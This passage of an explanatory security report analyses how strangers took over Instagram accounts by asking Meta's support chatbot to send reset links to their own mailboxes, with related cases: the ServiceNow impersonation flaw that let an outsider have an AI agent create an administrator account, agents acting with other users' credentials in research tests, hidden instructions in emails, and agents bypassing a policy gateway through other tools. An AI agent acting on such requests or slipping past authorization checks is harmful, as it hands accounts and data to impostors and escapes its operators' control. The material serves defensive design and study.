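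On this view, the AI was incidental to the attack, which worked because the code failed to properly compare the email address a person entered with those on the account. Programmers have known how to do this check for decades. If Meta had replaced the chatbot with a simple web form but kept the faulty code, strangers would still have entered their own addresses and received reset links. Repairing the comparison would have stopped the attack even with the chatbot in place, because the system would not have sent a link to an address that wasn't on the account, whatever a stranger persuaded the model to believe.

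The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026) describes a flaw in the login page of a major insurer with millions of users. Customers normally received a one-time code by text message at the number on file. But the login software also let a visitor's login request specify where to send the code, and it never checked that the address belonged to the customer. Someone who knew a customer's identifying details might have been able to have the code sent to their own mailbox and log in as that customer.

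The only AI involved was a testing agent from the security company Reflectiz, which found the flaw while the company was examining the site with permission. No support agent took part. The article is a sponsored piece by Reflectiz, which sells the agent, and it does not name the insurer, so outsiders cannot check the details. Similar flaws have appeared elsewhere, though. In 2024, GitLab's reset emails were misdirected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12492* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability listings of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a login plugin for online shops that let visitors in without confirming that they had entered a valid code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

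### A check on every path

The remedy is complete mediation, the rule that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", so that no path bypasses the check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight principles for designing secure systems and applies it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. Recovery there means restarting a computer system after a failure, but account recovery is also a special path that engineers build for unusual circumstances and that few people use.

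Two of their other principles help explain how a gap on such a path can last for weeks, as Meta's did. One is to keep protection mechanisms small and simple, because normal use does not reveal an unwanted way in. An honest user who types her own address gets her link whether or not the software checks the address against anything. The other is to refuse access by default and grant it only for a stated reason. A mistake in such a system tends to lock out someone who then complains, while a mistake in a system that allows everything except a list of forbidden cases tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

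Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against checking too narrowly. They write that finding out whether a user called O'Hara could read file X requires asking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of people who have access, and then who may change the rules for that list. The list of contact addresses on a consumer account is similar, because whoever can edit it can arrange to pass a later check.

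Daring Fireball's *Hackers Stole Instagram Accounts Simply by Asking Meta AI* (2026) quotes 404 Media's description of the attackers' video, where the password reset comes after the request to link a new address. If Meta's system saved the new address at the time of that request, Meta's planned comparison at the reset would have found a match, and the system would have sent the link. The comparison would stop the simpler sequence in Meta's letter, but complete mediation also requires a check on address changes.

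### A reset with the decision outside the model

In a design that follows the rule, the support agent can still talk to customers and start resets, but it no longer decides whether a reset goes ahead.

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes an action, such as sending a reset link for Ruth's account to a certain address.
2. The proposal goes to a policy check, an ordinary program that the provider's engineers wrote. This program ignores the conversation and looks up facts in the provider's own database.
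3. The program returns "allow" or "deny". A missing fact or an error counts as "deny".
4. Only after "allow" does the tool run, and it takes the address from the account record instead of from the model's text.
5. The model learns the result and explains it to the customer.

For a password reset and an address change, the rules might look like this. The seven days and the three links are arbitrary.

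```
decide_reset(account, requested_address):
    record = the provider's record for this account
    if record is missing or suspended:             DENY
    entry = the address in record that matches requested_address
    if there is no such entry:                     DENY
    if entry is less than 7 days old:              DENY
    if 3 reset links have gone out today:          DENY
    ALLOW, and send the link to entry
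    on any error:                                  DENY

decide_address_change(session, account, new_address):
    if session is not a full login to account:     DENY
    if new_address has not passed a code check:    DENY
    ALLOW, and notify every address already on record
    on any error:                                  DENY
```

A stranger who asks for a link to his own mailbox gets no link, however good his story, because that address is not on record, and if he gives Ruth's real address, the link goes to Ruth. The reset rule therefore works even when the provider does not know who is in the chat, which is useful because people who need a reset have not logged in. The provider should give the same reply in both cases, for example that a link is on its way if the address is on the account. Otherwise a stranger could try different addresses to learn which one Ruth uses.

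Prompt injection can change what the model proposes in step 1, but it can't change the date on which Ruth added an address. That protection lasts only as long as the model can't write the facts that the policy check reads. If the support agent can add a note to the account that says "identity confirmed", and the check accepts such notes, the model is making the decision again, one step earlier. For this reason, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when engineers are drafting the policy in advance.

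A check of this kind also makes it less important whether the attack was a prompt injection, because the repair is the same either way. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls it one, whereas Willison thought it hardly qualified. But The Decoder also argues that a step like a password reset needed a hard check, such as a confirmation sent to the original address or to a device the provider had already verified, and that the path open to the AI lacked one. Willison similarly complained that Meta had given its chatbot "the ability to fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

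### What agent toolkits check by default

The way developers build agents may partly explain why a large company shipped a system without such an old remedy. Most developers start from a framework, a library of ready-made code that connects a model to tools, and inherit whatever checks the framework performs.

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of three such products in 2026: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with the payment company Stripe. Zuvic looked for whether each framework checks the specific values the model has given a tool against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses to run it if they fail.

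None of the three did so by default. All of them control which tools an agent has, a practice Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. LangChain, for instance, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the values have the right form, and runs it. A form check can reject an address with no @ sign, but it accepts a stranger's address as well as Ruth's. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, then passes on the amount and customer the model supplied. In a support setting, an agent with permission to send reset links could send one for any account to any address unless the developer added another check.

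To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop with a tool that changes the bank account for the shop's earnings. A fixed request, standing in for the output of a deceived model, named an attacker's bank account, and LangChain's standard code carried it out. When the same request went through ScopeGate, a policy check Mellafe Zuvic had written, ScopeGate compared the account with an approved list and refused the request. Because the request was fixed, the test shows how the framework handles such a request but does not measure how often a real model would make one.

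The paper draws on a companion test of 27 models. Cheaper models suited to heavy traffic attempted an unauthorized action in about 60% of attack trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. Support chat gets heavy traffic, so providers have a financial reason to use the cheaper models, although the test does not show which models any provider runs.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised or malformed requests in a prepared set. An attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. An earlier version refused a payment if the amount was greater than a ceiling. It let through a special value called NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is not greater than anything. The corrected version follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about defaults by allowing a payment only if the amount lies between zero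 and the ceiling, which is not true of NaN.

There is less evidence that such a check lets legitimate requests through. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate requests, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Also, the tests concerned payments and refunds, where a shop can list its approved accounts in advance. Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a bug in the frameworks, since their design leaves this check to the developer, and any developer can add one. The audit makes it easier to see how a competent team could omit the check, but it does not show that this happened at Meta, which has not disclosed what its support tool runs on.

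### A worked design, and ways around it

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the policy check to a separate computer. The agent has no credentials for that computer, so it cannot edit the rules even if it is deceived. The design also addresses who is making the request, which the reset rule above did not address.

Each user gets a secret key at enrolment. The user's software signs every message with the key and adds a time stamp and a single-use random number, so nobody can replay an old message. The separate system, which Kodathala calls the gateway, verifies the signature and ties the conversation to that user. When the agent proposes a tool call, it must cite the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the values in the call are acceptable, and whether the tool has run too often. It records each decision in a log where later edits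 can be detected.

Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 models, and counted a model as failing a scenario if it made the dangerous request even once. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool, which Kodathala concedes is unsurprising because the policy forbade those tools. The more useful finding is that the result was the same for every model, so a provider could change models without affecting how well the gateway blocks forbidden tools.

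A comparison with a version that checked only the values in each request is more informative. In nine reconstructed incidents, the full design blocked every attack and this version blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needed, so the request looked acceptable and only the identity was wrong. Nine cases are few, and Kodathala wrote both versions, but the reason for the difference is clear enough. A policy that doesn't check who is asking must either let everyone use such a tool or block everyone from it.

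The design can also block legitimate requests, which matters for account recovery. In a simulated bank, Kodathala set the gateway to allow payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven requests that would have served the attacker, including two password changes, but it also blocked a customer's legitimate first payment to someone new. With the gateway, the agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%. The gateway wasn't needed to stop the attacks in this test, because neither of the two models tested let one succeed without it.

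Kodathala also found that the gateway could be bypassed. In trials with two agent programs, the developer's own tools for files, commands and web access were still enabled, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without sending the gateway a request. A provider that adds a policy check to its support agent can make the same mistake if it leaves the agent with access to an older reset function. Meta's "separate code path" may have been something similar, although the letter does not explain how the path came to exist. The most reliable fix in Kodathala's design is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot access anything they protect.

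### When an AI agent multiplied the harm

A flaw in ServiceNow's software fits the missing-check view less well. ServiceNow sells systems that large organizations use to run internal services such as IT support. Its chatbot could receive messages from outside programs, and it identified each sender by linking them to an employee's account. For some newer connections meant for AI agents, the software made this link using only an email address. The sender also needed a secret credential, but ServiceNow had shipped the same one to every customer. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, showed that an outsider with the credential could pose as any employee, including an administrator, without a password or a second factor.

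AppOmni reported the flaw, which it nicknamed BodySnatcher, on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The details became public in January 2026, when Knowles (2026) covered them in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

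Much of the evidence supports this view. An email address identifies a person, but anyone can type it, so software that accepts one as proof of identity has omitted a basic check. AppOmni's first recommendation is to require multi-factor authentication when linking accounts, which it says would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. *Issue 288* of a newsletter on the security of software interfaces groups the case with ordinary failures of authentication and authorization.

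But AppOmni judged that impersonation alone carried fairly little risk. An impostor could send messages to human support staff in an employee's name but could not see the replies. The serious harm came from an AI agent that ServiceNow supplied to its customers, which could create records of any kind. Posing as an administrator, AppOmni's researcher had the agent create an account and give it full administrative rights. The agent asked for confirmation before acting, but the impostor could give it in the same conversation. ServiceNow fixed both problems by replacing the shared credential and withdrawing the agent. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category for software that runs with more power than it needs.

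A policy check on the agent's actions might not have helped. According to the US National Vulnerability Database, quoted in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, the flaw let an outsider perform "the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". An administrator is entitled to create accounts, so a rule based on roles would have allowed an outsider impersonating one to do the same. Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. ServiceNow could have had a much better way to identify its customers' employees, because they already had logins and so were easier to identify than people who have lost every means of logging in.

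### Owners who have lost the address on file

Suppose the only email address on Ruth's account is a work address that her former employer has since closed. She has forgotten her password, so she asks the support agent to send a reset link to her new address. A stranger who wants her account makes the same request with his own address. In both cases the reset rule receives Ruth's username and an address that is not on record. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it must refuse both or help both. Better programming will not change this, because nothing the rule receives distinguishes Ruth from the stranger.

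A provider could also have the rule accept NIST's other recovery methods, such as a code that Ruth had saved on paper. Software can verify such codes as strictly as it compares addresses, so fixed rules can help any user who sets one up. Confirmation on a verified device, which The Decoder suggested, would help an owner who had lost only her mailbox. But each of these methods depends on something the owner arranged earlier and still has, and some owners will have none of them available.

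They are left with evidence that somebody has to weigh. Ruth might remember an old password, recognize private photographs, or write from a city where she has often logged in. The stranger may have learned or faked any of these, as the Instagram attackers did by disguising their locations. Software can combine such clues into a score and approve everyone above a certain mark. That applies a fixed rule to an estimate, so whoever chooses the mark is deciding how many thieves to let in for each owner turned away.

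Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a link to be sent to an unfamiliar address, and that 950 are owners and 50 are thieves. The address comparison refuses all of them. A reviewer who recognizes 90% of the thieves and wrongly refuses 10% of the owners would let five thieves in and turn away only 95 owners. But repeated attempts can defeat this kind of protection. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a thief who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9¹⁰), whereas the address comparison would refuse all ten requests.

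In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a "prescript" is a rule that people must follow before they gain access, and it introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". The provider could make room for such judgment in the reset rule by replacing the second "deny" with "refer", which would send Ruth's request to a reviewer. No fixed rule could settle whether the reviewer should believe her, but fixed rules could still limit the damage from a wrong decision by imposing a waiting period, sending notices to every old address, and leaving any second factor in place.

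If Meta always applies the address comparison it promised, the tool will refuse an owner in Ruth's position, even though Meta built it for people who are locked out. If Meta makes exceptions, a person or a model with the power to hand over the account will have to decide who qualifies.

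## The view that the agent held authority its users lacked

Another explanation of the Instagram takeovers focuses on the support tool's power to hand over accounts. The tool could reset anyone's password, and it did so at the request of strangers in the chat who had no right to reset other people's passwords. A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. On this view, the missing address comparison did so much damage only because Meta had let the tool send a reset link for any account to any mailbox.

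### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

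SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that might have prevented this. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write in SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could have refused to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and each new one would have required an update to the compiler. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when engineers gave the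 compiler a new permission.

The operating system checked the request to open BILL, as complete mediation requires, but it checked the compiler's permission to write there when it needed to check the user's. According to Hardy, the compiler acted for both the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it, and could not indicate whose authority a request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

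### The formal condition, applied to a support agent

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, states the problem formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), where o is an operation and r is the resource it acts on, and Priv(x) is the set of privileges that x holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege;
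2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

Each term has a counterpart in account support:

| Term | Hardy's compiler | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| User U | The customer running the compiler | The stranger in the chat |
| Deputy D | The compiler | The agent and its tools |
| Operation o | Write | Send a reset link to a chosen address |
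| Resource r | The file BILL | Ruth's account |
| Request | A command that names BILL as the output file | A message that names Ruth's account and the stranger's mailbox |
| Source of D's privilege | The home files licence | The provider's credentials for its account system |

The Instagram attackers' plain requests fit the definition, whether or not they count as prompt injection, because the conditions don't require a hidden instruction or even a misunderstanding by the deputy.

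Read literally, the definition also covers harmless cases. The user's request caused the compiler to write to STAT using a privilege the user lacked, as the engineers intended. Similarly, anyone can enter Ruth's username on an ordinary "forgot password" page and cause the provider to email her a link. These cases are harmless because the user doesn't choose where the output goes. Gallo refines the definition to account for designation, meaning who names the thing to be acted on. The faulty Instagram tool differed from a safe reset page in that it let the stranger name the mailbox.

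### When the deputy is a language model

Hardy's compiler received a file name in a known place, so a patient engineer could find every line that opened a file and decide which authority should apply. A support agent chooses both the tool and its target from a single stream of text that includes the customer's messages. Asking the model to identify whose authority it is using would not help much, because the customer can try to influence that output too.

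*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes language models as particularly susceptible to this problem because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem in which an agent acts on untrusted text with a user's authority. They recommend separately tracking who delegated authority to whom and where each piece of text came from. Both matter for a mailbox, since an agent needs permission to read it and the messages inside may come from an attacker.

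An agent can also use the wrong person's authority when nobody is attacking it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that serve many people and keep notes in a shared memory. The agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation where 99 invented users have accounts on services such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. When one memory held all 763 of the users' past logins, the five notes retrieved for a task included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the task needed. The agents seldom used these logins. In one comparison, DeepSeek Flash acted with another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes were worded one way, and in three of 60 when they were worded another way.

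The researchers then made the mistake easier to make. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login and presented it as part of the user's records. Seven models attempted the same 35 tasks. Each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. When no logins were stored, no model did either of these things. The benchmark's official check missed some of these errors. In one run, an agent used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and passed all nine tests.

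Writing the owner's name into each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. But when So and colleagues falsely named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek Flash used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19 of 35. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own credentials partly reduced misuse, from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. The researchers conclude that text naming an owner is not access control.

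The researchers designed this test to be risky, so it doesn't estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes. But it suggests that models rely heavily on statements about ownership in the text they read, and in a support chat a stranger writes some of that text. In a small follow-up test, the researchers added an unverified claim that pointed to another person's account. The same two models acted in that account in nine and eight of ten runs, and in none of ten without the claim.

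*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a month of authorized attacks on two agents that employees used through Slack, a workplace chat service. The agents acted through service accounts with excessive privileges instead of using the requesting employee's permissions. In conversations with several participants, one agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Two agents are too few to show how common these faults are, but their use of service accounts closely resembles the compiler's use of its licence.

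### Giving the agent the requester's authority

The remedy is to have the agent act with the authority of the person it serves. If Ruth is logged in, the agent can do for her what she could do herself in the settings menu. If a stranger logged in to his own account asks the agent to change Ruth's address, the request fails, as it would on the website.

Hardy achieves this with a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. (This is narrower than the "capability gating" that Mellafe Zuvic found in agent frameworks, which only controls which tools an agent has.) The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. It could not overwrite BILL on the user's behalf, because neither the compiler nor the user would have a capability for BILL.

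Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "No Designation Without Authority". They contrast it with access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Under such a list, a program refers to a resource by name, and knowing the name doesn't imply permission. BILL was such a name, and so is Ruth's username. They also answer the objection that an owner can't withdraw a capability after giving it away. The owner can instead hand out a reference to a relay, which passes requests on until the owner switches it off. A provider could give a support agent such a relay to Ruth's account and switch it off when the chat ends.

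For password resets, a provider could build a tool that sends a link to the address on file and has no parameter for any other address. Programmers would then not need to write code that compares addresses. An overlooked code path would also be less dangerous, provided that it too had access only to this limited tool. The main practical difference is that with a more powerful tool, programmers must remember to add a check to every path that reaches it.

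Rebuilding an existing account system this way could be expensive. Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. He also reports that systems built on capabilities from the start were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, though he worked for Key Logic, which developed a capability-based system.

#### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

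Web services often carry authority in tokens, which are signed pieces of data that one program presents to another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard RFC 8693, describe how a program can exchange a token that represents a user for a new one to use on that user's behalf. The new token can take two forms. Under impersonation it identifies only Ruth, so the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation it names both of them. In simplified form, a delegated token might contain:

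```
subject:  Ruth
actor:    support agent
scope:    change the contact address on Ruth's account
expires:  60 seconds after issue
```

The account system can then apply both Ruth's permissions and any extra limits on the agent, and log that the agent made the change for Ruth.

The standard doesn't guarantee a narrow token, because specifying the scope in the request is optional. Cancelling Ruth's original token also doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. This matters in long tasks, for which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a change in permissions interrupt the agents instead of waiting for the next task. Beede found that an agent's access to GitHub continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. The conventions for naming agents are also unsettled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format because existing specifications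 don't describe delegation consistently across different kinds of token.

#### Authority that can only shrink

An agent may pass part of a job to another agent, which may pass it on again. Gallo's model represents the authority at each step as a set of privileges, C₀ for the original request, C₁ for the next step and so on. At every step, the new set must be contained in the previous one:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

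It follows that Cₙ ⊆ C₀, so no agent in the chain can use a privilege that the original request lacked. If Ruth's request carries permission only to change her address, the last agent may be able to change it but can't read her messages.

Shrinking authority is not enough when one agent serves several people, because the agent might use a token from Ruth for a stranger's request, much as the models in AppWorld used the wrong person's login. Gallo also requires each step to provably continue the request that caused it. For the safety result, Gallo assumes that nobody can forge this proof, and leaves the cryptography to a separate design.

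Current agent frameworks do little of this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the authorization rules in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three frameworks had no built-in way to confine an agent's authority. MCP provided for short-lived tokens that work only with a particular server, but did not require authority to shrink when one agent delegates to another.

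Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that issues narrower tokens and checks every tool call. In 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions in a synthetic environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. One would expect this from a design that limits each agent to its task, so the result confirms that the program works more than it tests the idea. The check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which suggests that speed is not a good reason to omit it. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they didn't test the broker with a live model.

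### One request through such a system

A provider could combine delegated tokens with the kind of single-use permission that *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes. Suppose Ruth wants to replace an old email address.

1. Ruth logs in and opens the support chat. The provider exchanges her session token and the agent's own token for a delegated token that names both of them.
2. She asks the agent to change her address. The model proposes a tool call that contains her account name and the new address.
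3. A separate policy program checks that her account is within the token's scope. Following AgentCap, it also checks whether the policy allows this tool for the stated purpose, whether the agent has permission for any required earlier step, and whether the new address came from a trusted source.
4. If every check succeeds, the program issues a signed capability for this action on this account. In AgentCap's example policy for bank transfers, a capability works once and expires after 30 seconds.
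5. The agent presents the capability with its tool call. A gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the call matches the capability.
6. The tool sends a confirmation code to the new address, makes the change once Ruth has entered the code, and notifies her old address.

If a stranger logs in to his own account and names Ruth's account in a request, the request fails at step 3 because his token doesn't cover her account. Whatever he tells the model, it has no authority over her account that it could use on his behalf.

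The check on the address's source guards against a different attack. Suppose Ruth asks the agent to summarize her messages, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to change her address. Her token might well permit this, but the new address appears only in an untrusted message, so the policy program blocks the change.

In tests on two benchmarks of simulated attacks, AgentCap reduced the attacks' success rate in every setting, and to zero with GPT-5.4. Under attack, agents with AgentCap completed nearly as many of their users' tasks as agents without it, with a difference of at most 4.18 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and wrote the policies for the benchmarks themselves. A provider would have to write equally good policies for its own tools, and AgentCap offers no protection if a policy marks the wrong source as trusted.

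Permissions also cannot prevent every misuse of the access they grant. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is permitted and visible to outsiders. If Ruth lets an agent read her messages and write to a shop, an attacker might get the agent to put private details in a message to that shop.

The system also depends on the original login. In the ServiceNow case, an agent limited to the requester's authority would still have had administrator authority, because the outsider was posing as an administrator.

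### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Other designs restrict how text can influence an agent, instead of focusing on whose authority it uses. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle, including the following:

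- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results. In a customer-service example, one action directs the user to the settings page to change a password, so the agent doesn't change it.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model decides which tools to use before it reads any outside data. The data can affect what goes into a tool call but can't add another call.
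- **Two models.** One model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second reads the text but has no tools, and returns its answer under a label that the first can pass along without seeing what it stands for.
- **Context minimization.** The system removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request, so that the message can't influence how the model handles the result.

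CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the two-model pattern. One model turns the user's request into a short program that calls the tools and can send untrusted text to a second model. Dantuluri and Sundi explain that the program confines the agent to a plan based on the trusted user's request, and that tags on the data limit its use. Before each tool call, the system checks where the data came from.

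For example, Ruth might ask an assistant to send her receipts to her accountant. The resulting program already names the accountant, so a malicious receipt can't redirect the email, though it might alter the text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's restricted form of Python retains some features that make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow.

These designs mainly protect an honest user from hostile material written by someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planning before execution doesn't stop an injection in the user's own prompt, and in the Instagram takeovers the attacker was the user. If a stranger asks to link a new address to Ruth's account, a CaMeL-style agent that treats him as the trusted user could write a valid program to do it.

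Beurer-Kellner and colleagues address this with authentication in their customer-service example. Either the customer supplies credentials when the agent tries to act, or the system prevents the agent from accessing other customers' data during the session. The context-minimization pattern can also help against a hostile user, but it doesn't establish which account that user owns.

### Judging Instagram's assistant by Meta's own rule

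Meta had published guidance on this problem before the takeovers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared on October 31, some weeks before the company announced its support assistant. It advises that within one session an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

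An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

High Touch Support, the tool described in Meta's June letter, appears to have had all three. It accepted messages from people who had not logged in, could start recovery on their accounts, and sent links that let recipients set a new password. The tool broke the rule because it had no employee approving each reset and no working address comparison.

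It is less clear whether the intended design also broke the rule. In Meta's example, an email assistant can satisfy the rule by writing only to trusted recipients. A reset tool that could send links only to addresses on file would be similar, and the planned comparison might count as reliable validation. A company can't use the rule to determine whether its validation works on every path. Meta also cautions that the rule doesn't address excessive privileges and is no substitute for giving an agent as little authority as possible.

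Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks for human confirmation before it books anything, which protects Ruth if she is the one confirming. But in a recovery chat, the person asked to confirm may be the thief, who will approve the request, as the impostor in the ServiceNow case could. For a reset, approval has to come from someone other than the requester or through a channel the requester didn't choose.

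Willison (2026) gives simpler advice in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*: "Don't wire your support bot up to allow one-shot account takeovers!" A provider could follow it by letting the agent open a recovery request but not complete it, or reset a password but not remove the second factor. The agent might still act for the wrong person, but a single mistake would not hand over the account.

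### The user who cannot log in

Acting with the requester's authority works well for customers who have logged in. A locked-out user has no session and therefore no authority to delegate. In Gallo's notation, C₀ is empty, and because authority can only shrink, every later set is empty too. So no agent that handles Ruth's request can gain the right to reset her password.

The literature on delegation largely doesn't address this problem. Token exchange requires a token that represents the user, which Ruth can't obtain without logging in. Gallo's model covers what happens to authority after a person has established it, and excludes the first proof of identity. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent access resources on behalf of authenticated users, and puts logged-out users in the same category as outside files and web pages. That default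 is sensible, but it treats Ruth the same as the stranger who wants her account.

If Meta had applied the remedy strictly, the Instagram attacks would have failed, but the tool could not have helped locked-out owners either. Even an ordinary reset email uses authority that a logged-out visitor lacks, although it goes only to the address on file. If the owner has lost access to that address, a person or system must decide whether to grant her new authority. An attacker can try to deceive that person or system, so the remedy moves the confused deputy problem to the point where the provider first accepts proof of ownership.

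This move would still let a provider give the power to create recovery authority to one small program instead of the support agent. Limiting each token to one account would also limit the damage if someone gained control of the agent. But this limit would have done little against the Instagram attackers, who could take accounts one request at a time. If they could deceive the program that issued the tokens, they could ask it for a new one for each account.

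A better reply is to establish the authority before the user needs it. At enrolment, the provider could give Ruth a recovery credential that only permits starting recovery on her own account. It would not let anyone read her messages or remove her second factor. When she is locked out, she presents the credential, and C₀ then contains the privilege to start recovery. The agent can use only that privilege.

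The saved recovery codes in NIST's guidelines already come close to this. The account system itself must require the credential, so that the agent can't treat it as just one more piece of evidence in the conversation. Even if a stranger convinced the model that he was Ruth, the model would have no authority to start recovery without her credential.

This reply helps only people who received a credential and kept it. A provider would also have to issue credentials to existing users, probably the next time they logged in. It should require more proof than an open session before issuing one. Otherwise, an intruder already in Ruth's account could collect her recovery credential and use it to return after she changed her password.

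## The view that the agent can be trained and supervised to refuse

When a locked-out owner has no recovery credential, someone has to decide whether to restore her access based on her story and whatever evidence she can offer. A third view of the Instagram takeovers is that the support agent made this decision badly, and that a better-trained and better-supervised model would have refused strangers who asked for other people's accounts. On this view, the provider should improve the agent and can then let it keep resetting passwords.

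People who hold this view start with the owners who can't get back into their accounts under the earlier remedies. An agent can ask Ruth what happened, compare her answers with the account's history, and detect when a story doesn't fit. It can do this at any hour for every locked-out user.

A provider can also give a model far more practice than a new employee gets, by running it through thousands of simulated frauds before it serves a real customer. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models and find weaknesses "so we can fix them before wider deployment". OpenAI argues that existing ways of testing by attack don't scale, and that its latest models have outgrown the usual tests.

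Models are also improving quickly. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust than its predecessors". But the AI companies don't rely on training alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) combines training with isolation, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring, so a fair test of this view has to include the supervision as well as the model.

### How to train and supervise a support agent

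Instruction ranking means training a model to give some sources of text priority over others. In a support chat, the provider's instructions outrank the customer's, and both outrank text that arrives through a tool, such as an email the agent has opened. Developers present the model with conflicts, such as a customer asking for something the provider has forbidden, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red to produce harder conflicts, using self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

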